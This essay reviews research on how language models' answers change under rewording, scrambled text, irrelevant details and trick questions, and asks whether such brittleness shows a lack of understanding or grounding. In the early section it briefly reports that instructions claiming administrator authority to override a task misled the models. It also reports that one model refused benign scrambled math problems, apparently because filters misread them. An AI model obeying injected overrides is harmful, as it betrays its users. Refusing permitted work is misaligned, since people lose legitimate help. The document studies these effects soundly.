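Rewording did little harm to any of the four models. Even the most aggressive paraphrases reduced each model's accuracy by less than a fifth. The two stronger models also lost little accuracy from typing errors, new formats, irrelevant sentences and padding. Of the weaker two, GPT-4o mini was vulnerable to irrelevant sentences and padding, and Phi-4 mini to typing errors. Differences of a few points mean little with only 100 underlying problems. Phi-4 mini, for instance, did slightly better with padding than without it.

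Phi-4 mini is the only one of the four models limited to text. Irrelevant sentences barely changed its score, whereas GPT-4o mini, which also accepts images, lost 21 points. One pair of models is not enough to show what training on images does.

Conflicting instructions caused problems for all four models. These ranged from mild suggestions to commands, supposedly from an administrator, to override the task. They don't change the mathematics, but adding one is not as harmless as swapping in a synonym. A model that obeys one may have understood the problem but misjudged which instruction to follow.

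### Irrelevant material elsewhere

Irrelevant remarks in practical questions also had little effect on newer models. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added clauses such as one saying that a couch has a light gray cover. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the extra clause changed how often each chose the right action by at most 2.3 percentage points. These were single, fairly innocuous clauses, whereas the GSM-Symbolic clauses that lowered accuracy the most seemed relevant to the calculation.

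Aravindan and Kejriwal gave 13 models school problems with the first steps of a worked solution, altered those steps, and asked the models to finish the solution. Redundant remarks between the steps, such as a character's favorite number, lowered accuracy by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. False calculations lowered small models' accuracy by 50% to 60%, but larger models' accuracy by much less. In one example, a woman joins 9 groups with 4 other players in each, and the supplied step gives 9 × 4 as 15. Changing units, such as writing seconds instead of minutes, lowered medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5%.

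### Olympiad problems

School problems may be too easy to reveal much about strong models. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, altered olympiad problems for a competition. Entrants must predict, partly from a model's internal workings, whether a right answer will survive changes to the problem. To show that their changes can mislead current models, the organisers published examples, including these:

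| Model | Change | Right on the original | Right on the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Irrelevant information | 60% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in a different setting | 60% | 10% |

Each row covers a single problem, and all four Qwen3.5 rows cover the same one. The round percentages suggest about ten runs per version. If so, a gap at least as wide as 6 right answers against 3 would arise by chance about 37% of the time even if typing errors had no effect. A gap at least as wide as GPT-5.2's fall from 10 to 6 would arise by chance only about 9% of the time, but the organisers chose which examples to print. The table therefore suggests that rewording can still lower a strong model's accuracy on a hard problem, but it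 doesn't show how often that happens.

Most of these problems were also ones the model solved only some of the time. It was already close to failing on them, so a little extra difficulty could matter more than it would on a school problem.

### Text that is harder to read

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (April 2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues ran a larger test of eight models on the 2024 and 2025 problems from the AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students. They kept the original numbers because a model that fails with new ones may have reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake. Instead, they changed the text in 13 ways, some of which a reader would certainly notice. The table shows what a few of these changes do to the words "Let p be the least prime number".

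| Transformation | Result |
|---|---|
| Double negation | Let p be the not not least not not prime not not number |
| Opposites, with definitions supplied | Forbid p be the most antiprime number |
| Words in reverse order | number prime least the be p Let |
| Letters reversed within each word | teL p eb eht tsael emirp rebmun |
| Alternation with the words of another problem | Let Let p ABCD be be the a least tetrahedron prime such number that |

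Other transformations interleaved the letters of two problems, reversed the order of sentences, wrapped words in meaningless brackets, or laid the text out along a path through a grid. For every transformation except double negation, which needs no explanation, the researchers described the change in plain English in the prompt and told the model to undo it before solving the problem. They ran each problem 8 times on the closed models and 16 times on the open ones, whose parameters anyone can download.

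GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Among the open models, accuracy fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. All the models did relatively well with substituted words and double negation, which leave most of the text readable. The open models did badly when the text was out of order or laid out in a grid. Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems when the letters of two problems alternated, or when the text zigzagged across several rows.

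Golikov and colleagues attribute part of this to tokenization, because scattered letters become many separate tokens that the model must first reassemble. Reading direction also mattered. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% with rows and about 1% with columns.

A transformed question is therefore a decoding task followed by a mathematics problem, and a wrong final answer could come from either part. The researchers consider the decoding trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule, but it still uses up a model's tokens. They counted an answer as wrong if the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. On text written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced 27,000 tokens on average and answered no questions correctly, so many of its failures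 probably came from running out of tokens, which is a different problem from failing to recognize a synonym.

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, which puts it among the weaker models by score, but Golikov and colleagues found that it had mostly refused to answer. They suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions, though they did not test this. The score shows that the model is unreliable on such prompts, but not whether it could have decoded them.

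The open models in this benchmark take only text, while the closed ones also accept images. The results fit the prediction that extra input channels help, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of image input from the effects of size, training and computing budget, which also differ between the two groups.

Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. The open models, which ranged from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem after solving the others. In the models the researchers could examine, the middle and late layers still directed 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while working on the last one. Attention measures how much each part of the text feeds into the next step. The researchers plausibly attribute the errors to this leftover attention, but they did not remove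 it to see whether accuracy recovered.

### Questions whose expected answer is missing

Some tests remove the familiar answer from a question. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (August 2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models reason through medical exam questions, on which they score nearly perfectly, or exploit patterns in their training data. They replaced the right option with "none of the other answers", so a model could no longer pick the answer it recognised and had to rule out every remaining option. Accuracy fell, though less in models trained to reason at length.

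This is a bigger change than a paraphrase. Rejecting every diagnosis on a list is harder than spotting the right one, and a model may have learned from exam questions that "none of these" is rarely correct. Students who practise on old exam papers could pick up the same habit. The study gives good reason to doubt that high exam scores carry over to unfamiliar cases, but it doesn't measure brittleness under rewording. The models it tested are also more than a year old.

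Golsefid made some school problems impossible to answer, so that the right response was to point this out. The four models did so for 92% to 95% of questions with essential information missing. When a question rested on an impossible premise, the three larger models pointed it out only 7% to 8% of the time. Otherwise they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4 mini, the weakest at ordinary problems, pointed out the impossible premise 47% of the time. The prompt's instruction to return a final numerical answer may have contributed to these failures, but the models had the same prompt when they correctly declined to answer questions with missing information.

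### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Nobody had altered the question to produce this error. It mentions a short distance, which usually favours walking, and doesn't state that the car has to be at the car wash.

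In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models for Opper, a company that sells access to them. Eleven answered correctly on a single try. He then ran each model ten more times.

| Right answers in 10 runs | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
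| 7 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 models, including Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Ten runs are too few to show that a model is reliable. A model that answers correctly 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all ten right. A single run is even weaker evidence. Perplexity's Sonar passed the first time by arguing that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It then failed all ten repeats with much the same argument. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two options, 71.5% correctly chose to drive.

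In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay says that the failing models are typically small or have extended reasoning switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky says that the example no longer works because models have learned it from the internet. If she is right, researchers can now learn little from a correct answer to the car wash question and need new questions of the same kind.

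Li and colleagues wrote such questions and also examined the original more closely. They first measured how strongly each of seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive". Six models preferred "walk" in all six wordings of the car wash question. Rewording did not change their wrong answer, so these models were not brittle in the usual sense.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. The preference for walking to the coffee shop faded as the distance grew, as it should. The preference for walking to the car wash followed a similar curve, shifted somewhat towards driving, even though the models should not have preferred walking there at any distance. The six models switched to driving to the car wash at distances ranging from 200 metres to 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was right at every distance, but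 mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

A model can therefore get the question right just by favouring the car. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of practical questions that differ by a small edit, such as replacing a couch too heavy to carry with a lamp. The edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the best choice, so the model should change its answer, unlike with a perturbation. A model's selectivity is p(A) − p(R), where p(A) is how often it chooses the action that meets the requirement when the requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it chooses that action when the requirement is gone. A model that always answers "drive" scores 1 − 1, or zero.

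| | Requirement applies: p(A) | Requirement removed: p(R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The last column uses unrounded figures. The models were the versions available in July 2026, and each answered every question seven times. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which their raters largely agreed.

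Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in nearly a fifth of its answers it also acted on one that did not. Models also still made the original mistake of overlooking that a thing has to be at the destination. GPT-5.4 got 47% of those questions right. The ten models together said "drive" only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted. Danilevsky may be right about the famous example, but learning it has not fixed the general problem.

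Instructions placed before the question can greatly change how often a model answers correctly. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone. A prompt that made it set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised the score to 85%. In the follow-up *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with the same framework. When the framework was placed inside longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, the model scored 0% with one and 30% with another.

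These experiments used only the version in which driving is right, so the results could reflect either better reasoning or a stronger tendency to say "drive". Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three reasoning prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved selectivity, and only by about 4 percentage points.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 requests that sound reasonable but cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and added numbers that make each one look like a calculation problem. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and decline to carry out the task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models failed more often when a request contained more irrelevant numbers.

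In 44% of all cases, GLM-5.1 pointed out what was wrong and then did the task anyway. Wu and colleagues revised and selected their items to make a strong model fail, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in everyday use.

### What has become steadier

Models have improved most clearly on ordinary school problems. Changes to wording, names, numbers or format that once moved scores by many points now lower the better models' scores very little, and an irrelevant sentence seldom misleads them. There is less evidence on reordering. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled reversed words and sentences, but only in a test whose instructions explained how to restore the order. None of these studies tested the newest models on problems whose premises had been shuffled without warning.

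Models remain much less reliable when they have to reject a question, or when an obvious cue conflicts with an unstated requirement. Their ranking also varies between such tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most selective of the ten models on the paired questions but avoided only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' traps. The paired questions always offered a sensible action, while the traps required the model to refuse the task.

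Text-only models vary too. Several lost about half their accuracy on scrambled competition problems, but the text-only DeepSeek R1 was more selective on the paired questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. The only results here for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 come from the traps, so it is unknown how well they handle plain rewording. It is also unknown for models released since the summer of 2026. The olympiad's organisers plan to publish their results in December, which should show more systematically how often small changes cause strong models to make mistakes on hard problems.

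## Whether failing under small changes shows a lack of understanding

Newer models rarely get a school problem wrong just because someone reworded it, but small edits still mislead them on harder or stranger questions. Critics often take such failures to show that a model never understood. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), which proposes a framework for judging understanding, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis have catalogued mistakes by language models and treat them as signs that the models lack understanding. Whether the mistakes show this depends on how often a system that does understand would make them too.

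### From a wrong answer to a lack of understanding

Suppose a model correctly answers that a train leaving at 9:40 on a 35-minute journey arrives at 10:15, but gives 10:05 when the question uses "sets off" instead of "leaves". A system that had understood the first question would have recognised the second as the same question and given the same answer. The model therefore had not understood the first question either, and must have reached 10:15 in some way that depended on the wording.

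The best defence of this inference is that understanding a question includes recognising it when it is reworded. A pupil who can answer "What is seven times eight?" but doesn't know how to respond to "Multiply seven by eight" seems to have learned a response to a particular string of words. Moore's claim that understanding requires reliability supports the same conclusion.

The defence assumes that the pupil knows the new words. Someone who has never heard "multiply" may still understand the first question. This is rarely a problem with everyday synonyms, because a model that fails on a rewording with "sets off" has usually handled that phrase correctly elsewhere. The inference is therefore strongest when the rewording uses only words that the model is known to use well.

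It also assumes that machines understand in the way people do. Mitchell and Krakauer survey a dispute about humanlike understanding, and *Understanding Understanding* reports their conclusion that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", since machines might understand differently. A machine with its own mode of understanding might fail where no person would. But anyone who defends a model this way has to explain what that mode consists of and which failures would count against it, because otherwise the defence excuses every mistake.

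Few people would draw the conclusion from a single slip, so it is better to treat the inference as a matter of probability. Let p be the probability, before the test, that a system understands. Let a be how often a system that understands fails a rewording anyway, and b how often a system that relies on a shortcut fails one. Then:

probability that it understands, given that it failed = a × p / [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

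In the table, p is 50% and b is 30%.

| How often a system that understands fails anyway (a) | Probability that a system that failed once understands |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 50% |

One failure is strong evidence against understanding in the first row and no evidence in the last. A success is much weaker evidence. With a at 2%, passing one rewording raises the probability of understanding only from 50% to 58%. Passing ten would raise it to about 97%, but only if the tests were independent, and rewordings of one question are rarely independent. The main objections to inferring a lack of understanding from failure are mostly reasons to think that a is higher than critics suppose.

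### Graceful degradation

*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) includes robustness in its definition of grounding. It proposes replacing the question of whether a system is grounded with an audit of how far it is. Its example is a kitchen robot that is told, "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl". The audit checks whether the robot itself connects words with things, whether "red" and "mug" keep their meanings, and whether the whole command leads to the right object because of something the robot learned. It also checks whether the robot can handle new combinations such as "behind the bowl" and whether it still understands the command under small disturbances.

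For that last criterion, the tester first declares which disturbances count, such as typing errors, paraphrases or poor light. If ε is the size of a disturbance and d is the distance between what the system takes the original and the disturbed command to mean, then Quigley and Maynard require, for a stated share of cases, that

d ≤ ω(ε), with ω(0) = 0

In a system that degrades gracefully, the tolerance curve ω rises slowly from zero. A robot that receives "the red mg" and can't choose between two red mugs has lost a little of the meaning, but one that goes to the refrigerator because of the missing letter is brittle. Quigley and Maynard classify some systems as accurate but fragile, and they call accuracy "a useful number, but a poor story about understanding".

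This standard is more careful than the simple inference because it allows for some failures, so one wrong answer cannot settle the matter. When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, every failure on a single question looks like a sudden collapse. Researchers can see whether a model degrades gracefully only by averaging over many questions while increasing the disturbance step by step.

However, if robustness is part of what "grounded" means, a brittle system is less grounded by definition, so the definition cannot show that models are brittle because their words lack a connection with the world. Quigley and Maynard do not base their case against text-only models on brittleness. They credit these models with local robustness on linguistic tasks, but object that success at tasks in the world did not shape what the models learned.

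One of Quigley and Maynard's own examples also shows that a system can be brittle without mishandling meaning. In a system of formal logic, explicit rules fix what every symbol means and how symbols combine, and the system follows them perfectly. Yet a typing error that turns "cat" into "car" can change the meaning completely, because the system cannot recognize a near miss. Quigley and Maynard regard this as a limit on what such systems are for, not a fault in formal logic.

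### A map that the mistakes concealed

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone pointed out that tests comparing people and machines can miss an underlying ability. A model may fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, just as a child may know the answer but lose track of long instructions.

One objection is that people could excuse any failure by saying that the model has a hidden capacity. Anyone who claims that a model could correctly answer a question it keeps getting wrong therefore needs independent evidence. A dispute about taxi routes provides an example of such evidence.

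In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as north or east. The models never saw a map, but almost every next move they predicted was legal.

Vafa and colleagues use a simple game to show why such a score proves little. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with 7 columns and 1,000 rows, and any column that is not full is a legal choice. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board. Vafa and colleagues devised stricter tests. For instance, a model that tracks location correctly should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection.

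The taxi models did badly on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from one model's routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The models' route planning also broke down when the researchers introduced detours. The researchers concluded that the models had no coherent picture of the city, and that this made them fragile.

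Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a largely accurate map inside the model trained on random routes. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's internal state with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its internal state to place the taxi next to its destination. The model then predicted the move that would complete the trip from there in at least one test scene for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. The map's streets were somewhat less clear. When the researchers activated an intersection and supplied a move, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets and was among the five strongest responses for 93.3%.

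The model's map stays intact, but the model sometimes misidentifies its position on it. It represents each of 4,516 intersections as a direction in its internal space, with most of the variation among them confined to 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48.1 degrees, whose cosine is about 0.67. A signal of strength s for the true intersection therefore also registers at roughly 0.67s for the neighbour. Interference of about 0.33s in the neighbour's favour is enough to make the wrong intersection register more strongly, so halving the signal also halves the interference needed.

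Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. A taxi that mistakes one for another can still make a legal turn and then recover its position. The serious errors come on long rides far from the destination, where the signal weakens and interference grows. Training rides began 9 moves from their destination, whereas the rides used to reconstruct the map began a median of 32 moves away. The model made an illegal move on 8.5% of those rides, and on 25.6% of rides in the detour test, which replaced its choice with the least likely legal move three-quarters of the time. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move on the reconstruction rides by 63% to 90%, depending on what had caused the failure.

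Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same place. The model located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including 94 pairs that failed the test of shared continuations. So for this model, it was a mistake to infer an incoherent map from bad routes. Their detailed analysis covers only the model trained on random routes, and the models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes may have poorer maps.

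The critic's reply still has some merit, because a driver with an accurate map who loses track of the car after forty turns has not mastered getting around the city. Beckmann and colleagues treat learning a city's layout and navigating it reliably as separate achievements, and the model is much better at the first than the second. Anyone who infers a lack of understanding from a failure therefore has to specify what the system fails to understand.

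### Mistakes that people make

People who plainly understand a question can also get it wrong. In what psychologists call the Moses illusion, many people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. The content of an argument can mislead people too. "All birds have lungs, penguins have lungs, so penguins are birds" sounds more convincing than the same argument about cats, though neither is valid. Images that researchers have subtly altered to make image-recognition programs misclassify them can also sway people who see them for only a fraction of a second.

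*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that survey researchers have long known that equivalent wordings of a question can change the pattern of people's answers. It found something similar when a language model labelled material for business research. Rearranging the clauses of the instructions moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while substituting synonyms moved them by only about 3. The comparison between people and models is imperfect because many survey questions ask for opinions. A respondent who has never considered an issue may form a view on the spot, and a shift in that view does not mean that the respondent misunderstood the question.

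Because people make mistakes too, we shouldn't demand perfection from a model, but this excuses only the mistakes that people also make. The rate at which people fail a particular test roughly estimates a, the failure rate of systems that understand. In the car wash survey, 28.5% of people chose to walk, and presumably most of them understood the question. A model's wrong answer there is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks understanding than a wrong answer to the reworded train question, which hardly any adult would get wrong after answering the original.

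It also matters whether more time or attention corrects a mistake. People who fall for the Moses illusion usually notice the error when a friend repeats the name slowly, and people who get a longer look at an altered image can normally see what it shows. A model's wrong first answer resembles these lapses if the model corrects it when given room to work through the question, but the comparison is much less convincing if the model keeps producing arguments for the wrong answer.

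### Brittleness that comes from the scoring

Some measured failures are scoring errors. A common way to score multiple-choice tests compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and takes the highest as its choice, without looking at its written reply. If the instructions lead the model to favour a different format, such as "(2)" instead of "B", this method can pick an option the model would not have chosen in a written reply. Other scoring programs search the reply for a fixed pattern and reject correct answers that don't fit it.

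In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the scoring method affects this variation. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, each with 12 versions of the instructions surrounding the questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first scored Google's small open model Gemma-2 by comparing the probabilities it gave the answer options. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a second language model judged Gemma-2's written replies instead.

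Model rankings also became more consistent. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on the same benchmark. The scoring method made little difference on a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program could already recognise equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artefact of evaluation.

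Their data also support a less reassuring conclusion. For each benchmark, human annotators marked one model's replies to 50 questions, each asked with all 12 versions of the instructions. The next table shows how often a question got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 versions |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
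| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond (very hard science) | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six together | | 73% |

On the remaining 27% of questions, at least one version of the instructions changed whether the answer was right. Random sampling cannot explain this, because the models chose the most probable token at every step. These changes don't show in the average accuracy, which stayed steady, as it did for the hypothetical model that answered 90 of 100 questions correctly in each of five wordings.

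Even so, not all of these changes count against understanding. Gemma-2 probably guesses at many of the GPQA-Diamond questions, and a guess may well vary with the instructions. In those cases the model never had a dependable answer, so it lacks competence on the question. Changes on easier questions are stronger evidence against understanding, but there are fewer of them, and the models in the study are small and now fairly old.

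### Facts that a model holds but cannot retrieve

A model might also store a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked. For example, it may answer correctly when asked where the band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk club), but not when asked which famous band played its first show there. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish facts that a model lacks from facts that it stores but cannot retrieve in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*.

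They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To find out whether it could use the fact, they asked four questions without the passage. Two ran in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, each pair in two phrasings. Every model answered each question eight times, and g(q) is the share of gradable answers to question q that were correct. Their definitions are:

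- a model encodes a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage;
- it knows the fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% directly. When they could "think" by producing intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%.

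Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since passing at least one of two tests is much easier than passing all of four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any one test and the tests were independent. It would count as encoding 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but knowing only about 66% (0.9⁴), even though all the tests were equally hard. Tests about the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect is probably smaller, but the two percentages are still not directly comparable.

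Other results in the study do not depend on that contrast. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions ran in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. On multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder for most models, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce. Thinking reduced GPT-5's gap between the two directions from 9 points to 2.

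Gemini 3 Pro also did worse on rarer facts. It encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular, and it directly recalled 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts, respectively. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, which is consistent with newer models' steady performance on reworded school problems. However, they compared overall patterns, so rephrasing could still have changed some individual answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

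The critic can reply that a model which completes a sentence only in its original surroundings has learned it by rote, which does little to show that the model understands it. Calderon and colleagues themselves reserve "knows" for facts that a model can produce in every phrasing and direction they tried. Someone who understands what it means for Oasis to have first played at the Boardwalk should see that the two questions are about the same event.

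Results from models with built-in thinking provide some evidence against this reply. These models recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Much of what looked like rote storage was therefore accessible with more effort. But the study covers only single facts from an encyclopedia, and a model could recall all of them and still misunderstand how they bear on a problem.

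### When word order changes the meaning

A system can fail in the opposite way, by treating two sentences alike when their meanings differ. A system that ignored word order would respond the same way however a sentence was shuffled, so it could not tell "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" from "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Robust understanding requires a system to respond to changes in meaning as well as to stay consistent when the meaning is the same.

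In *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026) compared models with brains on this point. They wrote 108 sentences in six groups. Within a group, the sentences shared many words but differed in who did what to whom, in the verb or in added details. Thirty people read each sentence up to four times in a brain scanner.

For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a model's vectors for the two sentences were. They correlated the two sets of similarities. They focused on the 918 pairs within the six groups, because sentences from different groups are easy to tell apart by their words alone. Another 502 people went online and rated how similar pairs were in meaning.

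| How the model represents a sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformer vectors, average for five models | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate vectors for the doer, the action and other roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The brain figures are for areas that process language. The negative values arise largely because some models rated sentences with swapped roles as very similar, while people's brain activity distinguished them more clearly. Transformers did better than an average that ignores word order but worse than the two methods built to represent structure.

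Fodor and colleagues explicitly deny that this shows transformers miss who did what to whom. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. The method that best matched the brain data also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles in each sentence. GPT-4, itself a transformer, could evidently identify the roles, even though the vectors that other transformers produced for whole sentences did not reflect them the way brain activity did.

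All the correlations with brain activity on these pairs were small, and people's similarity ratings had almost none. People's own judgements would therefore fail a test of understanding that required a match with brain activity. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different for the ratings to match the brain data, since the online raters compared two sentences while the people in the scanner read one at a time. They also acknowledge that they used a small set of similar sentences and measured brain activity over a single three-second period, although people build up a sentence's meaning gradually.

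A reviewer of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, noted that the structural methods matched the brain most clearly in visual areas, so the appearance of the sentences may have influenced the results. The reviewer also noted that a different measure of similarity could turn a positive correlation into a negative one, and that a transformer did best when all the sentences were included. The study still gives reasonable evidence that models and brains organise sentence meanings differently. This matters on Moore's account, which defines understanding by similar internal states, but much less to someone who judges understanding by what a system can do with a sentence.

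### When a failure counts against understanding

A failure is evidence against understanding to the extent that nothing else explains it. Six conditions rule out most of the alternatives.

1. The change keeps the right answer, or alters it in a known way, and people have checked this. For *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to wording, three experts examined 35 pairs of questions for each benchmark and type of change, and judged whether the original answer still held.
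2. The scoring accepts every correct form of the answer, so that "10:15" and "a quarter past ten" both count.
3. The model reliably answers the original question over repeated runs, and fails the changed version more often than chance would explain.
4. The change does not make heavy demands on some other ability, such as unscrambling letters or deciding which of two conflicting instructions to obey.
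5. People who understand the original cope with the same change when they have similar time and information.
6. The failure persists when the model has room to reason, and recurs across many questions.

A failure that meets all six conditions is good evidence that the model does not understand that kind of question well. It does not show that the model understands nothing, because a model may grasp one subject much better than another. Evidence from inside the model can still change the conclusion, as it did with the taxi map. It can also strengthen the case that a model lacks understanding, if researchers find that altering only a superficial cue changes its answer.

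Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer scrambled competition problems, but this case fails the fourth condition because its safety filters may have caused the refusals. GPT-4o mini scored 21 points lower when school problems contained irrelevant sentences, which comes much closer to meeting all six conditions. The answers were numbers, the drop was large, and few people who can do the sums would expect a remark about the colour of some pages to change the result. GPT-5.2 did worse on a reworded olympiad problem, but this case is harder to judge because one hand-picked problem cannot show that the failure recurs.

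## Whether the lack of grounding causes the brittleness

Even if a model's failures show that it does not understand robustly, a lack of grounding is not necessarily the cause. GPT-4o mini accepts images, yet irrelevant sentences in school problems misled it.

If missing grounding causes brittleness, models that take in images should be less brittle than text-only models. Text-only models should stay brittle however developers train them, and adding images to a model's training should make its answers to written questions less brittle.

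Most of the evidence concerns pictures, because researchers can easily add them to a model's training or leave them out. We can learn less from it about referential grounding, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think even text-only models can have.

### Brittleness in systems that take in images

An adversarial image is a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a program misclassifies it. Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple program looks for dogs by multiplying the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by +1 or −1 and adding up the results, and a typical dog picture scores 3,000 above the cut-off. If every pixel's brightness moves one step on a scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000. The program no longer detects a dog, although the picture looks the same. Real image networks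 are more complicated, but small changes can add up in them too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced these failures to "non-robust features", patterns in the training data that predict the right label very well but are brittle and make no sense to people. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns, so on this account they cause its mistakes as well as much of its success.

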